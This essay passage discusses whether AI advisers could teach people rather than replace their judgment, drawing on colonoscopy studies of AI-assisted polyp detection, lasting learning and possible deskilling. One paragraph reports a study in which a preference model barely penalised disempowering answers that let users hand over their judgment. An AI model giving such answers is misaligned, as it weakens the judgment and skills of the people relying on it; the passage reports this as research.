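An adviser can also teach. Bhumibol relied on his advisers at first and later acted on his own judgment. An AI adviser could explain its reasons, set practice cases and gradually help less as the learner improved. It could also give an ordinary citizen the kind of analysis that once required a ministry.

There is good evidence that AI can improve people's work while they are using it, as it did for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors. Evidence of lasting learning is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to persist after they removed the AI, but they found no significant gain. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced and the best detectors improved faster. Doctors gain experience over three years anyway, so AI may not have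 caused the improvement.

These results are weak evidence of what a good AI teacher could do, because the Norwegian system only alerted doctors to suspected polyps with a box on the screen and a sound. A system that asked doctors to commit to their own answer before it gave one might have a different effect.

Developers would probably have to build such teaching in deliberately. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. On 360 artificial prompts that invited users to hand over their judgment, picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but this training did not reliably lead it to favour answers that returned the decision to the user.

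Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI. Such trials could show whether the AI caused that fall.
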